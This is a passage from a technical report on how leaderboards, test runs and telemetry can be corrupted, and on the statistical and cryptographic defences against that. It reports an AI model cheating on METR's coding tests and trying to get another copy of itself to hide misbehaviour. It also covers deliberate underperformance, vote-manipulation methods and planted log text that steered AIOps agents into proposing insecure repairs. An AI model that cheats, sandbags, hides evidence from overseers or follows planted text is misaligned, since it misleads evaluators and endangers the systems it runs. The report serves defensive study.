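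| Votes from | Number of votes | Reversed | Deleted, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Deleted, Huang and colleagues | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, language models as judges | 49,938 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 25 | 50 | 28 | none found |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | 18 | none found |
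| MT-Bench, human graders | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | 92 | none found |

The refit confirms that each number is enough to change the top model, but a smaller set might also do it. "None found" means only that the search found no such set within its limit of 5% of the votes. In WebDev Arena, the search missed a much smaller set. Reversing a vote has roughly the same effect as deleting two, so if 12 reversals are enough, about 24 deletions should be too. The search found a set of 179 deletions, while Huang and colleagues found one of 18.

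In Chatbot Arena, the two deleted votes were losses by the runner-up, GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it overtakes GPT-4-0125-preview. The runner-up had taken part in more comparisons than any other model, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the change.

MT-Bench held up much better. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert graders may be the reason. But their MT-Bench data cover only six models. They also found that a ranking's sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores, so six models of very different ability would be hard to reorder whoever graded them. Neither human voters nor language-model judges gave consistently more robust rankings.

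Publishing confidence intervals gives limited protection against manipulation. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the search at a chosen boundary in each ranking instead of the top place, and required the lower-ranked model to end up so far ahead that the two models' 95% intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, the number of reversals needed rose from 1 to 12, still only 0.02% of the votes. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for votes that someone selected for their effect.

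The overall ranking withstands manipulation much better than any single model's position does. Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes on Chatbot Arena changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 possible pairs of models, and reversing 30 random votes changed almost nothing.

### What a voter could do

The worst-case searches assume strong contamination, meaning that someone can read every stored vote and then choose which to alter. An operator, a dishonest employee or an intruder in the database could do this. An ordinary voter can only add votes, on pairs the website picks, without seeing the models' names.

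Hiding the models' names from voters gives only weak protection against manipulation. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simple software recognised a target model from its answers more than 95% of the time when the voter could choose the prompt. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used prompts that other users had written. They recognised openly released models with a precision above 80%, and models available only as a paid service 40–50% of the time.

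Waiting for a pair that includes the target model is the bigger obstacle. *Exploring and Mitigating* used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate a voter who votes only when the target model appears. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 false votes, but the voter had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast them. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts. Models near the bottom have fewer votes and are easier to move. The model in 129th place rose four places with 381 votes and 24,000 prompts.

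Min and colleagues made this manipulation more efficient by also using votes on other models. Because the scores are fitted jointly, a vote that lowers a rival's score helps the target even when the target isn't in the contest. In their simulation, 20,000 votes lifted a model by about ten places on average, compared with about four when they used only votes on the target. Some models gained five or six places without appearing in any of the new comparisons. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

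The headline numbers, hundreds of votes in Min and colleagues' study and a few thousand in *Exploring and Mitigating*, are not comparable. Min and colleagues count every comparison the adversary sees as a vote, so their figures should be compared with the tens of thousands of prompts in *Exploring and Mitigating*. The "hundreds" must also refer to small changes in rank, since moving ten places took 20,000 votes, or about 2,000 per place.

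Fleisig and colleagues tested a faster rule for casting false votes on about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models. With up to 10,000 false votes, their rule raised models by as many as 15 places, while the slower method of Min and colleagues raised them by as many as 20. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes on the leaderboard, so the same small gain might take around 100,000 false votes on Chatbot Arena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes.

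All of these are simulations on stored votes, and the researchers deliberately avoided manipulating the live rankings. Their main results mostly assume that the voter recognises the models. When Min and colleagues hid the models' names in half of the comparisons, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six.

### Changing a rank with honest votes

A ranking can also change when no vote is false. Suppose model B beats model A in 55 of 100 comparisons. Then a third model, C, is added and compared 100 times with each of them. A wins 90 of its comparisons with C, and B wins 70, so A has 135 wins in total and B has 125. When every pair has been compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins, so A moves ahead of B even though voters still prefer B in direct comparisons.

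The ranking depends on which models are included because people's preferences don't follow the formula exactly. If they did, adding C would make no difference on average. Fleisig and colleagues trace this to the Bradley–Terry fit's close relationship to the Borda count, an election rule that scores candidates by how many others each voter ranks below them. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and political scientists have documented people there nominating extra candidates to take advantage of the rule's dependence on who is running.

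In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, adding up to ten copies of a well-chosen model raised another model by as many as 15 places, though the average was under three. Skewing the prompts towards a subject or language in which a model excels also raised that model by up to 15 places, even if every voter chose the answer they preferred. Combining added copies with skewed prompts moved one model by 45 places, and nine models by more than ten.

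An operator can cause such changes without meaning to. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, as might happen when a developer retires a model. This moved 28 other models in the ranking, one by ten places. Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that private testing before release, uneven sampling and unannounced retirements had favoured some developers on Chatbot Arena. The operator published a reply, and Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of the problem as debated.

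None of these votes is false, so ε is zero and no method for finding or resisting false records applies. The remaining problem is which prompts and rivals a ranking should reflect, and that can't be determined from the votes.

### What the defences achieved

Chatbot Arena's operators worked with the researchers behind *Exploring and Mitigating*, who told them of the weakness in August 2024. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast a user could vote and checks for suspicious users, and was adding logins and a further bot test. The study expresses the cost of an attack as

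(accounts needed × price of an account) + (actions × price of an action) + cost of learning to recognise the model

Without defences, only the last term matters, and the study estimates it at about $440. The table lists what several defences added and what they cost.

| Defence | Studied by | Effect | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, with a cap on actions per account | *Exploring and Mitigating* | An adversary who needs 45,000 prompts needs 450 accounts if the cap is 100 | People may vote differently once they are identifiable, and a low cap also stops busy honest users |
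| Counting each prompt only once | *Exploring and Mitigating* | Adds about $2.20 per action | Little use if a model's answers are easy to recognise whatever the prompt |
| Adding noise to the published scores | *Exploring and Mitigating* | Exposes voters who copy the public ranking to look normal | Everyone else sees a less accurate ranking |
| Suspending users who repeat the same choice | Min and colleagues | Removed 80% of the gain from the simplest strategy | Does not catch an adversary who varies the votes |
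| Discarding votes that contradict the current scores | Min and colleagues | The best strategies still gained 6–7 places at the strictest setting | Also discards honest upsets |
| Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models | Fleisig and colleagues | Cut the largest gain from extra entries from 15 places to 8 | The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places, and the honest ranking changes too |

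At $2.20 per action, the 45,000 prompts needed to move from second to first would cost about $99,000. That would deter a hobbyist, but a developer whose sales depend on the ranking might consider it cheap. A well-funded adversary could also pay real people to vote, which *Exploring and Mitigating* describes as almost impossible to prevent.

Discarding surprising votes does more damage than the table shows. At the strictest setting, the filter rejects any new vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. If a model really wins 75% of its comparisons with another, the filter keeps all its wins and deletes all its losses, so it wins every comparison in the new data. It would also be hard to notice that an old score was wrong, because the filter throws away the votes that contradict it.

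Checking each user's votes against the usual pattern catches careless adversaries, but most alarms are false when few users are dishonest. In Min and colleagues' simulation, an adversary who sometimes voted like everyone else cut the detection rate to about 20% and kept more than 85% of the gain from manipulation.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest correcting for skewed prompts by grouping similar ones and giving each group equal weight. This removes the benefit of flooding the site with one kind of question, but someone has to choose the groups, and that choice also affects the ranking.

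### Ranking methods with a guarantee

An operator can use a method that tolerates false votes instead of trying to keep them out. In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) were the first to study the Bradley–Terry formula under strong contamination. They worked out how much corruption there can be before the scores are no longer identifiable.

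Datar and Rajkumar (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, measure manipulation by the number of dishonest voters rather than the number of false votes. They assume that dishonest voters know the method and every honest vote, and may work together. Rank Centrality, a popular alternative to the maximum-likelihood fit, does badly when even a small fixed share of voters is dishonest. Datar and Rajkumar's method gives a reliable ranking as long as honest voters outnumber dishonest ones. Like any guarantee based on counting sources, this one offers little protection if one person can open a thousand accounts.

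Another method, from *CURATRON* (2024), can identify a small number of corrupted results in the table of win rates between every pair of models. Its theorem allows at most n/(1024μ²) corrupted entries, where n is the number of models and μ, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the information is spread across the table. For a leaderboard of 300 models, this limit is less than one, so the theorem does not cover even one corrupted entry, although the method may still work in practice.

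If six votes may be false, no ranking method can establish that a model leading 505 to 495 is really ahead. The guarantees also assume that honest voters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but the effect of adding models shows that they don't quite follow it. To publish only what the votes support, an operator can report models as tied when the gap between them is smaller than the assumed ε could produce. Khosravi and Huo similarly give each claim a corruption budget, the number of false votes it can withstand.

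### When a model cheats on its test

A model can itself produce misleading records during a graded test. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

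METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

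| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the runs in which a model cheats can bias its score. Suppose that in 100 runs, a model honestly passes 40, honestly fails 30 and cheats in the other 30. The pass rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the analyst discards those runs, and 70% if it counts as success. If cheating had been impossible, the model would have scored between 40% and 70%, depending on how many of the 30 it could have solved properly. The 57% figure is right only if it would have solved them at the same rate as the rest. A model that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have scored lower. Discarding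 also removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

In this example, the analyst has identified every suspect run and knows ε exactly. The ability being measured is still uncertain by 30 points because the records of those runs don't show whether the model could have done the work within the rules.

METR's three readings also suit different purposes. A company that wants software written to its specification needs to know how often the model does the task as set, so it would count a run that cheated as a failure, whether or not the model could have done better. Someone assessing the danger of a model that ignores its instructions may care more about what it can achieve by any available means. Counting cheats as successes comes closer to measuring that, but it could overstate what the model can do, because a bug in a test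 environment may not exist elsewhere. Better statistics can't settle which reading to use, because that depends on what the test is for.

Any cheating that METR failed to detect remains in the data as a false pass, so even the 11.3 hours may be too high as a measure of honest work. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how much the model cheats.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its best competitors. OpenAI had supplied those benchmark results, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response, but it also says readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

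### When a model underperforms on every task

In tests of dangerous abilities, a model or its developer may want a low score rather than a high one. Suppose a system can pass 90% of the runs in such a test but deliberately fails two thirds of those, chosen at random, so that it passes only 30%. Its records look exactly like those of an honest system whose true pass rate is 30%.

The bounds in terms of ε assume that at least a share 1 − ε of the records come from the clean distribution. They don't help here, because none of the records come from the behaviour the analyst wants to measure. Even the passes come from a system that was passing less often than it could, so ε is effectively 100%. If the model held back on only 5% of the tasks, the usual bound would apply.

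A random audit would miss this too. An auditor who regraded 300 runs would find every grade correct, because the failed runs really did fail, and would conclude that ε was below 1% even though the recorded pass rate was 60 points too low. Using more testers doesn't help if the model underperforms for all of them, since comparing sources only works if some of them are sound.

If nobody cheated, the passes still give a lower limit on a system's ability. A system that passes 30% of its runs can pass at least that many, apart from sampling error. But the records give no upper limit, which a safety test usually needs.

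Evidence about underperformance must come from outside the scores, such as from the model's written reasoning or its behaviour when it has no reason to think anyone is testing it. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and saw the model reason about the test environment. METR also learned of incidents inside OpenAI, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such conduct was still easy to see. It says it could become more worried if a later model showed much less of this conduct, because that model might have learned to evade detection, and ruling that out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

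## How well does telemetry withstand manipulation?

Running systems produce telemetry as a by-product, whereas people collect votes and test runs to judge a model. Operators use telemetry to find faults, decide which software to trust and, increasingly, tell AI agents what to repair. It differs from the records discussed so far in four ways, each of which violates an assumption of the basic theory.

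| Feature of telemetry | Assumption it breaks | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading depends on earlier ones | Honest records are independent draws | Error bars come out too narrow, and an adversary can shift the baseline slowly |
| One machine sends many records | The adversary controls a small share of the records | A single compromised machine can supply most of the data |
| Outsiders write part of the content | Every record is either honest or false | A genuine log line carries text that an adversary chose |
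| Records can disappear | The analyst knows how large a share is missing | The surviving records are all genuine but unrepresentative |

Dependence on earlier readings weakens tests for tampering the most. Suppose the response times in data set B came from one busy server, and each reading had a correlation of 0.9 with the next, falling by the same factor with each further step. The 1,000 readings would then estimate the mean only about as precisely as 53 independent ones, and the typical sampling error of their mean would be 2.8 ms instead of 0.6 ms. A recorded mean of 203 ms, which independent honest readings would almost never produce, would be unremarkable. Dependence has less effect on the limits on bias. An adversary who replaces 5% of the readings can't push the median outside the 45th to 55th percentiles of the honest readings, whether or not these are independent.

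Many monitoring systems compare new readings with recent ones, so an adversary can shift the baseline by changing the readings slowly. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an hour's average differs from the previous day's average by more than 2 ms. If false readings raise the hourly average by 0.1 ms every hour, the gap settles at about 1.25 ms and the monitor never raises an alarm, although after 1,000 hours the recorded average is 100 ms too high. A fixed baseline from trusted data would expose the drift within a day, but it would also trigger alarms whenever the service really changed.

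When one machine sends many records, the analyst can count ε by machine, as with untrusted batches. The other two features need different remedies.

### Planted text that misleads AI agents

AIOps is the use of AI to run computer systems. An AIOps agent is typically a language model that receives an alert, reads the system's telemetry, works out a cause and proposes or carries out a repair. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an outsider with no access to a system's internals can steer such an agent through the telemetry alone.

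The attack works because systems often copy part of a failed request into an error log. The outsider sends requests that are bound to fail and that contain a plausible but false explanation of the errors, with a recommended repair that would weaken the system's security. The flood of errors also triggers the alert that activates the agent, which then finds the false explanation in the logs it has to read.

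Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on three test applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service). They used two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, and repeated each combination five times. They report an average success rate of 90%, though the 20 failed runs they list would make it 89%. A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted. Another language model judged this, and a manual check of 20 trials found no errors in its judgments.

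The attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 96% of trials and against the newer GPT-4.1 in 84%, so later models may be less vulnerable. The hotel service was the hardest target because outsiders could write only into the URLs it recorded, and URL encoding garbled their text. The reported success rate there was still 82%, and a real attacker could try more than once.

Pasquini and colleagues also tested ordinary prompt injection, in which planted text openly orders a model to drop its task. They tried ten standard versions, three times each, in the setting that had been easiest for their own attack, and none worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of these trials and ignored it in most of the others. The false explanations in their own attack succeeded because they fitted the agent's task. They also got past three existing detectors of malicious instructions. In some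 runs the agent added correct details, such as the exact version of the server software, which would make the false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

The median protects an estimate by giving every record the same small influence. An agent that reads text lacks this protection, because one persuasive line can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. The line accurately records a request that someone sent, so a random audit comparing the log with the requests received would find nothing wrong.

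Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence that removes the outsider's words. Before deployment, the operator sends a harmless marker through every public entry point and notes where it appears in the telemetry. Software then builds templates for those records. When the agent later asks for a log, the defence puts a neutral label, such as "User#12", in place of each field an outsider could have written. The same content always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors but can't read what the user wrote. With the defence on, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before.

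This defense protects only the fields the operator found, and it can miss text with no regular structure. It does not stop someone who has corrupted the agent's tools or other sources of information. An outsider can also still control when the agent starts by causing a real burst of errors. Decoys, the fake resources that defenders set out to attract intruders, increase the exposure, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, because an intruder who can write to a decoy can expect a defender's system to read the result.

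The harm a misled agent can do depends on its authority. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 works on agents that run networks and computer systems. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change a system themselves.

### False success reports

False numbers in telemetry can also mislead an agent. In the scenario mentioned earlier from *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, an adversary steers a coding agent towards a malicious library by distorting the recorded success rates. The scenario is hypothetical, and the paper does not test it on a real agent. A small number of false records might be enough. For example, if a secure library has worked in 970 of 1,000 recorded runs and a malicious rival in 47 of 50, either 32 added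 false failures for the secure library or 51 added false successes for the rival would give the rival the higher success rate.

The damage can then continue without further false reports. A malicious library may do its advertised job while also stealing data, so users who now receive it send genuine reports of success. Fewer people use the secure library, so few new reports about it arrive to dilute the false ones. An analyst who audits the latest records would find that most of them are true.

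*LLM-enabled Applications* recommends watching for changes to the scoring rules, in addition to the checks on event counts and dominant accounts described earlier. Someone who redefines success so that an error code counts as a pass can reverse the result of a comparison without falsifying any record.

### Hijacked sensors over time

When a sensor reports repeatedly, the analyst can judge it by its history. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) studies how much that history helps. In its model, n sensors measure the same process over T rounds, and an adversary controls a share ε of the sensors throughout. After each round, the analyst must publish an estimate of that round's true mean and cannot revise it. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all rounds.

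One option is to run a robust estimator separately in every round. The adversary can then cause the same small error each time, and the total error over T rounds grows as √T. For example, if the 100 measurements in data set C arrive one at a time, and 5% of the sensors are hijacked and always report 1 when the true mean is 0, each round's average is off by 0.05. The total error is 0.5 after 100 rounds and would be 5 after 10,000.

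A running total for each sensor exposes this attack. After 25 rounds, a hijacked sensor's readings add up to 25, while an honest sensor's total has a standard deviation of 5. Fewer than one honest sensor in a million would have a total that high. If the analyst drops the hijacked sensors at that point, the total error stops at 0.25.

Smaller distortions stay hidden for longer but gain the adversary nothing. A sensor that always reports 0.1 takes 2,500 rounds to stand out equally clearly, and by then the total error is again 0.25. The adversary could also make hijacked sensors report too high in some rounds and too low in others, so their totals look normal. Their reports would still move together, and the filter can detect this when it searches for excess variance.

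Kane and colleagues prove a guarantee against every strategy of this kind, provided ε is below some small constant. Their fast method has a total error of order √ε · log T if the honest readings have bounded variance, and

ε · √(log(1/ε)) · log T

if their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's and the covariance is the identity matrix. Apart from the factor log T, that is as good as the best possible error for an analyst who waits until the end. For 10,000 rounds, ln T is about 9, whereas √T is 100. If the readings are also independent across rounds, even the logarithm can go, but the method they give for this needs a number of sensors that grows as 2 to the power of the number of measurements. For 100 measurements, that is about 10³⁰ sensors.

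The guarantee allows a sensor's readings to depend on its earlier ones, which removes one of the main obstacles to using robust statistics on telemetry. But it requires the honest sensors to be independent of each other and to follow the same distribution, so an honest thermometer in a slightly warmer room would eventually look hijacked. After 100 rounds, a permanent offset of half a standard deviation would make it stand out as clearly as the hijacked sensors in the example above. The total number of sensors hijacked over the whole period must also stay small. An intruder who controls only 5% of the sensors at any moment, but moves from one group to the next, could eventually corrupt every sensor's history.

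### When logs, metrics and traces agree

Operators usually have several records of the same events. Logs describe single events, metrics are counts and measurements over time, and traces follow a request across services. Comparing them can reveal tampering that no single source would show. If a gateway counted 10,000 requests but the service's log contains 9,900, either 100 entries are missing or the two systems count differently.

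The comparison is only as precise as the less detailed source. Many systems keep traces for only a sample of requests, say 1%. For 10,000 requests, the analyst would then expect 100 traces, give or take about 10, and losing 100 requests would lower the expected number by only one. Delays, retries and clock errors also cause discrepancies without any manipulation, so a strict check raises many false alarms.

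Agreement between telemetry sources is stronger evidence when the sources are unlikely to be corrupted together. If an adversary had a 5% chance of corrupting each of three sources, independently, all three would be false about once in 8,000 cases. If one machine produced all three and had a 5% chance of being compromised, all three would be false in 5% of cases, and the second and third sources would add nothing. An analyst can judge how independent two records are by asking what an intruder would have to control to alter both. For example, response times measured on customers' devices are a better check on a server's log than another file on the same server.

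In Pasquini and colleagues' study, the diagnosis could be wrong even when the sources agreed. In their step-by-step example, an agent reads metrics, then logs, then traces. The attacker caused a real burst of errors, so accurate records would show it in every source, and only the planted text gave a false reason for it.

Systems with several agents have the same weakness. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) lists false assumptions shared between agents among the main ways such systems fail. If three agents read the same poisoned log, their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add that a defence based on correlations can't distinguish a real causal link from a correlation an adversary has created. Their alternative learns a causal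 model from past telemetry and allows the agents to take only actions that fit it. This could prevent some rash responses, but the model may have learned the wrong causes if the past telemetry was also false.

### Records that never arrive

Telemetry is often lost for reasons connected to its content, even without an adversary. A server that crashes under load may lose the log lines that show the load. An intruder who deletes evidence creates the same pattern deliberately. Because the remaining records are all genuine, a method that looks for false records will not detect the deletion.

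Numbering the records makes the problem much easier, because the analyst can count the gaps. If 900 of 1,000 numbered pass/fail reports arrive and 540 are passes, the full set contained between 540 and 640 passes, a pass rate of 54% to 64%. Without numbering, the analyst can't tell how many reports are missing, so the pass rate could be almost anything.

For measurements, Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data*, study what the survivors can show about the mean. In their model, every record has some chance of arriving, and this chance may depend on its value, but only within limits. A share r of records is lost at random. Beyond that, an adversary can withhold records selectively, as long as a record of any given value still arrives with a probability of at least 1 − r − w. (Ma and colleagues call the two quantities ε₁ and ε₂.)

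Suppose the response times in B are normal with a standard deviation of 20 ms, nothing is lost at random, and the adversary can suppress each reading, whatever its value, with a probability of up to 20%. The analyst wants to know whether the true mean is 200 or 202 ms. If it is 202, a million readings would include about 1,866 above 260 ms, of which at least 1,493 should arrive. If it is 200, there would be only about 1,350 such readings before any suppression, and the adversary can't invent more. The analyst can therefore distinguish the two cases with a million readings, but with 1,000 the counts would be far too small.

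The analyst can separate closer and closer means by looking further out in the tail, so the error eventually shrinks to zero. But when an adversary replaces 5% of the readings, an error of 2.5 ms always remains possible. Ma and colleagues also point out that their guarantee holds even when most of the data are affected, whereas under Huber contamination the error can be arbitrarily large once half the records are false. Their guarantee fails if readings of some size never arrive, as when a service crashes on every request above 250 ms and logs none of them.

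The table shows how wide the shortest valid interval for a normal mean is, up to a constant factor, when a fixed share of the n records is missing.

| What the analyst knows | Records were in fact lost at random | Records were in fact withheld selectively |
|---|---|---|
| The limits on loss (r and w) | 1/√n | 1/√(log n) |
| The standard deviation, but not the limits on loss | 1/√(log n) | 1/√(log n) |
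| Neither | does not shrink | does not shrink |

An analyst who can't rule out selective loss has to accept a wider interval even when the loss was innocent, just as with an unknown share of false records. But the analyst can use the numbering to check whether records are missing, while clean-looking values are no evidence that the records are true. If nothing is missing, the interval shrinks as 1/√n without any assumption about the adversary.

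### Reports randomised for privacy

Some software collects sensitive data from devices and protects it with local differential privacy. Each device adds randomness to its data before sending it, so a single report reveals little, but the average over many devices is still informative.

In the simplest version, every device has a true value of 0 or 1, for instance whether the user has opened a certain kind of file. It reports the true value with probability p and the opposite value otherwise. The analyst then undoes the effect of the randomness:

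corrected share = (recorded share of 1s − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose every device's true value is 0, but an adversary controls 5% of the devices and makes them always report 1. If honest devices report their true value with probability p = 0.75 and the opposite value otherwise, they report 1 a quarter of the time. The recorded share of 1s is then 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05, or 28.75%, and the corrected estimate is 7.5%. With p = 0.525, the recorded share is 50.125% and the corrected estimate is 52.5%, so the analyst would conclude that more than half of the devices have the value 1 when none of them does.

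Stronger privacy increases the effect of each lie because it makes honest reports less informative. If each device reports its true value with probability p = 0.525, a population of all 0s produces 47.5% 1s and a population of all 1s produces 52.5%. A 100-point difference in the true share of 1s becomes a 5-point difference in the reports, so the correction has to multiply differences by 20. A lying device ignores the instruction to randomise and always sends the value it chooses, and the correction multiplies the effect of that report too. Each lie counts for p/(2p − 1) devices, which is 1.5 at p = 0.75 and 10.5 at p = 0.525.

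| Probability of a true answer (p) | Most that one report can change the odds about a device | Estimate when the true share is 0 and 5% of devices always report 1 | Typical sampling error with 100,000 honest devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 times | 5.6% | 0.1 points |
| 0.75 | 3 times | 7.5% | 0.3 points |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 15% | 0.8 points |
| 0.525 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 3.2 points |

Collecting data from more devices reduces the sampling error, which is why companies with very large numbers of users can offer strong privacy and still get useful estimates. It doesn't reduce the bias if the adversary still controls the same share of devices.

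When p = 0.525, a better formula would not help the analyst. Suppose the adversary's devices report 1 with 97.5% probability if every honest device has the value 0, and with 2.5% probability if every honest device has the value 1. Either way, 1s are expected to make up 50% of all reports, so the analyst can't tell the two populations apart. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2021) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that this weakness is general. When privacy is strong or there are many possible answers, a small share of users can completely hide the true distribution from any protocol in which each user sends a single report with no further exchange. They also found that protocols with the same accuracy on honest data can differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation.

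In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) studied surveys that estimate how common each of many items is, such as visits to particular web pages. Some protocols let a single report support several items, so a fake user can promote every item the adversary chooses in one report. The researchers tested countermeasures, including forcing the estimated shares to be non-negative and add up to one, and searching for groups of suspiciously similar reports. These worked in some settings and did little in others.

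A later method, *LDPRecover* (2024), tries to estimate what the false reports contributed and subtract it. That can help if the adversary's behaviour roughly matches the method's assumptions, but it can't separate two populations that produce the same data. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021) proposed a cryptographic remedy in which each device proves that it followed the randomising procedure. A lying device can still start from a false value of 1, but it must then randomise that value like every other device. In the example above, the corrected estimate would be 5% at any level of privacy, because each lying device would again count as only one device.

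Asking each device many times would expose one that always reports 1, as with untrusted batches, but each additional report, if freshly randomised, would reveal more about the honest devices, which defeats the purpose of randomising. Cheu, Smith and Ullman see their results as a reason to develop cryptographic methods that keep individual answers secret and add noise only to the total.

### Tamper-evident logs

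Cryptography can show whether anyone altered a log after it was written. The usual tool is a hash, a short code computed from the data, which changes if anyone alters even one character. Each batch of records includes the hash of the previous batch, so if someone changes an old batch, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. A digital signature shows which program wrote the batch, and gaps in the sequence numbers reveal missing records.

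*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a system of this kind built for AI agents. A collector checks each batch before storing it and periodically sends the latest hash to a separate place. Without that separate copy, someone could delete the end of the log and leave a shorter but intact chain. Before an agent reads a stretch of the log, a verifier labels it complete, truncated, tampered with or interrupted by a gap. Events, such as a service changing from "ready" to "degraded", appear as typed fields. Free text is stored separately, and an agent has to request it. The security information adds less than one byte per record.

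He and Yu tested the design on the hotel service and the online shop, two applications that Pasquini and colleagues had also used. The results are impressive, but some of the tests were easier than they seem.

- **Altered storage.** The system detected all 500 changes, which included flipped bits, deleted records and missing endings. These are the changes that hashes and sequence numbers exist to catch, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.
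- **Events that did not happen.** In 60 cases, an agent had to decide whether a healthy service had suffered a fault while a neighbouring one was failing. With conventional telemetry, agents wrongly blamed the healthy service 26.7% of the time. With the new system, they never did. When He and Yu cut network connections in 30 further trials, the verifier reported incomplete data every time.
- **Planted instructions.** With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, 39 of 50 attacks succeeded on plain text logs and 31 on a standard structured format, but none on the new system. GPT-4o gave similar results.

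In 48 of the 50 planted-instruction trials, the agent never opened the free text. The result therefore shows that agents could usually diagnose these faults without it, but provides very little evidence about what happens when they do read it. He and Yu describe the warning labels around such text as a mitigation without a formal guarantee. Their example of a planted instruction is also a direct order, the kind that failed against Pasquini and colleagues' agents, rather than a plausible false diagnosis. Direct orders often worked in He and Yu's plain logs, which shows how much their success rate depends on the agent and the task.

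Storing hashes has become common advice for agent records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping identifiers, hashes and labels, with pointers to the content, because logging everything in full is too expensive. A matching hash shows that the content has not changed since someone computed the hash.

A signed log chain cannot show that the logged content was true. He and Yu exclude compromised machines, dishonest collectors, stolen signing keys and events that a program never passes to the logging software. A hijacked sensor can sign a false reading, and the chain will preserve it unchanged. Likewise, a certificate that no fault appears in a complete log covers only the faults that the software was set up to record.

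Such a log changes which adversaries the statistician must consider. If the program that writes the records is trustworthy and the adversary can reach only the storage, nobody can alter or replace stored records unnoticed, and deletions leave gaps the analyst can count, except among records newer than the last external checkpoint. If the adversary controls the program, the log helps little. A developer who runs the tests in data set A could no longer read all 1,000 results and then edit 50 of them, but could still have the program record some fails as passes as they occur. Every signature would be valid, but with an ε of 5%, the honest pass rate could still be anywhere from about 55% to 65%.

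## How does poisoning training data differ from corrupting an estimate?

People use the votes, test runs and log lines discussed so far to judge a system. Developers also use data to build one, by training a model on texts, images and labelled examples. Data poisoning means adding or altering some of these training examples to change how the trained model behaves.

Writers disagree about how broadly to define data poisoning. Bahng and Zhang call strong contamination a natural model of it, since the adversary reads the data set and then plants malicious points in it. According to Blanc, Lange and colleagues, security and machine-learning researchers commonly use the term for a weaker adversary, who sees the honest sample but can only add to it. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, include any harm done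 to a model through its training data. That covers backdoors, behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Of the forms of poisoning, backdoors differ most from the problems that robust statistics was built to solve.

### What a poisoner wants and can do

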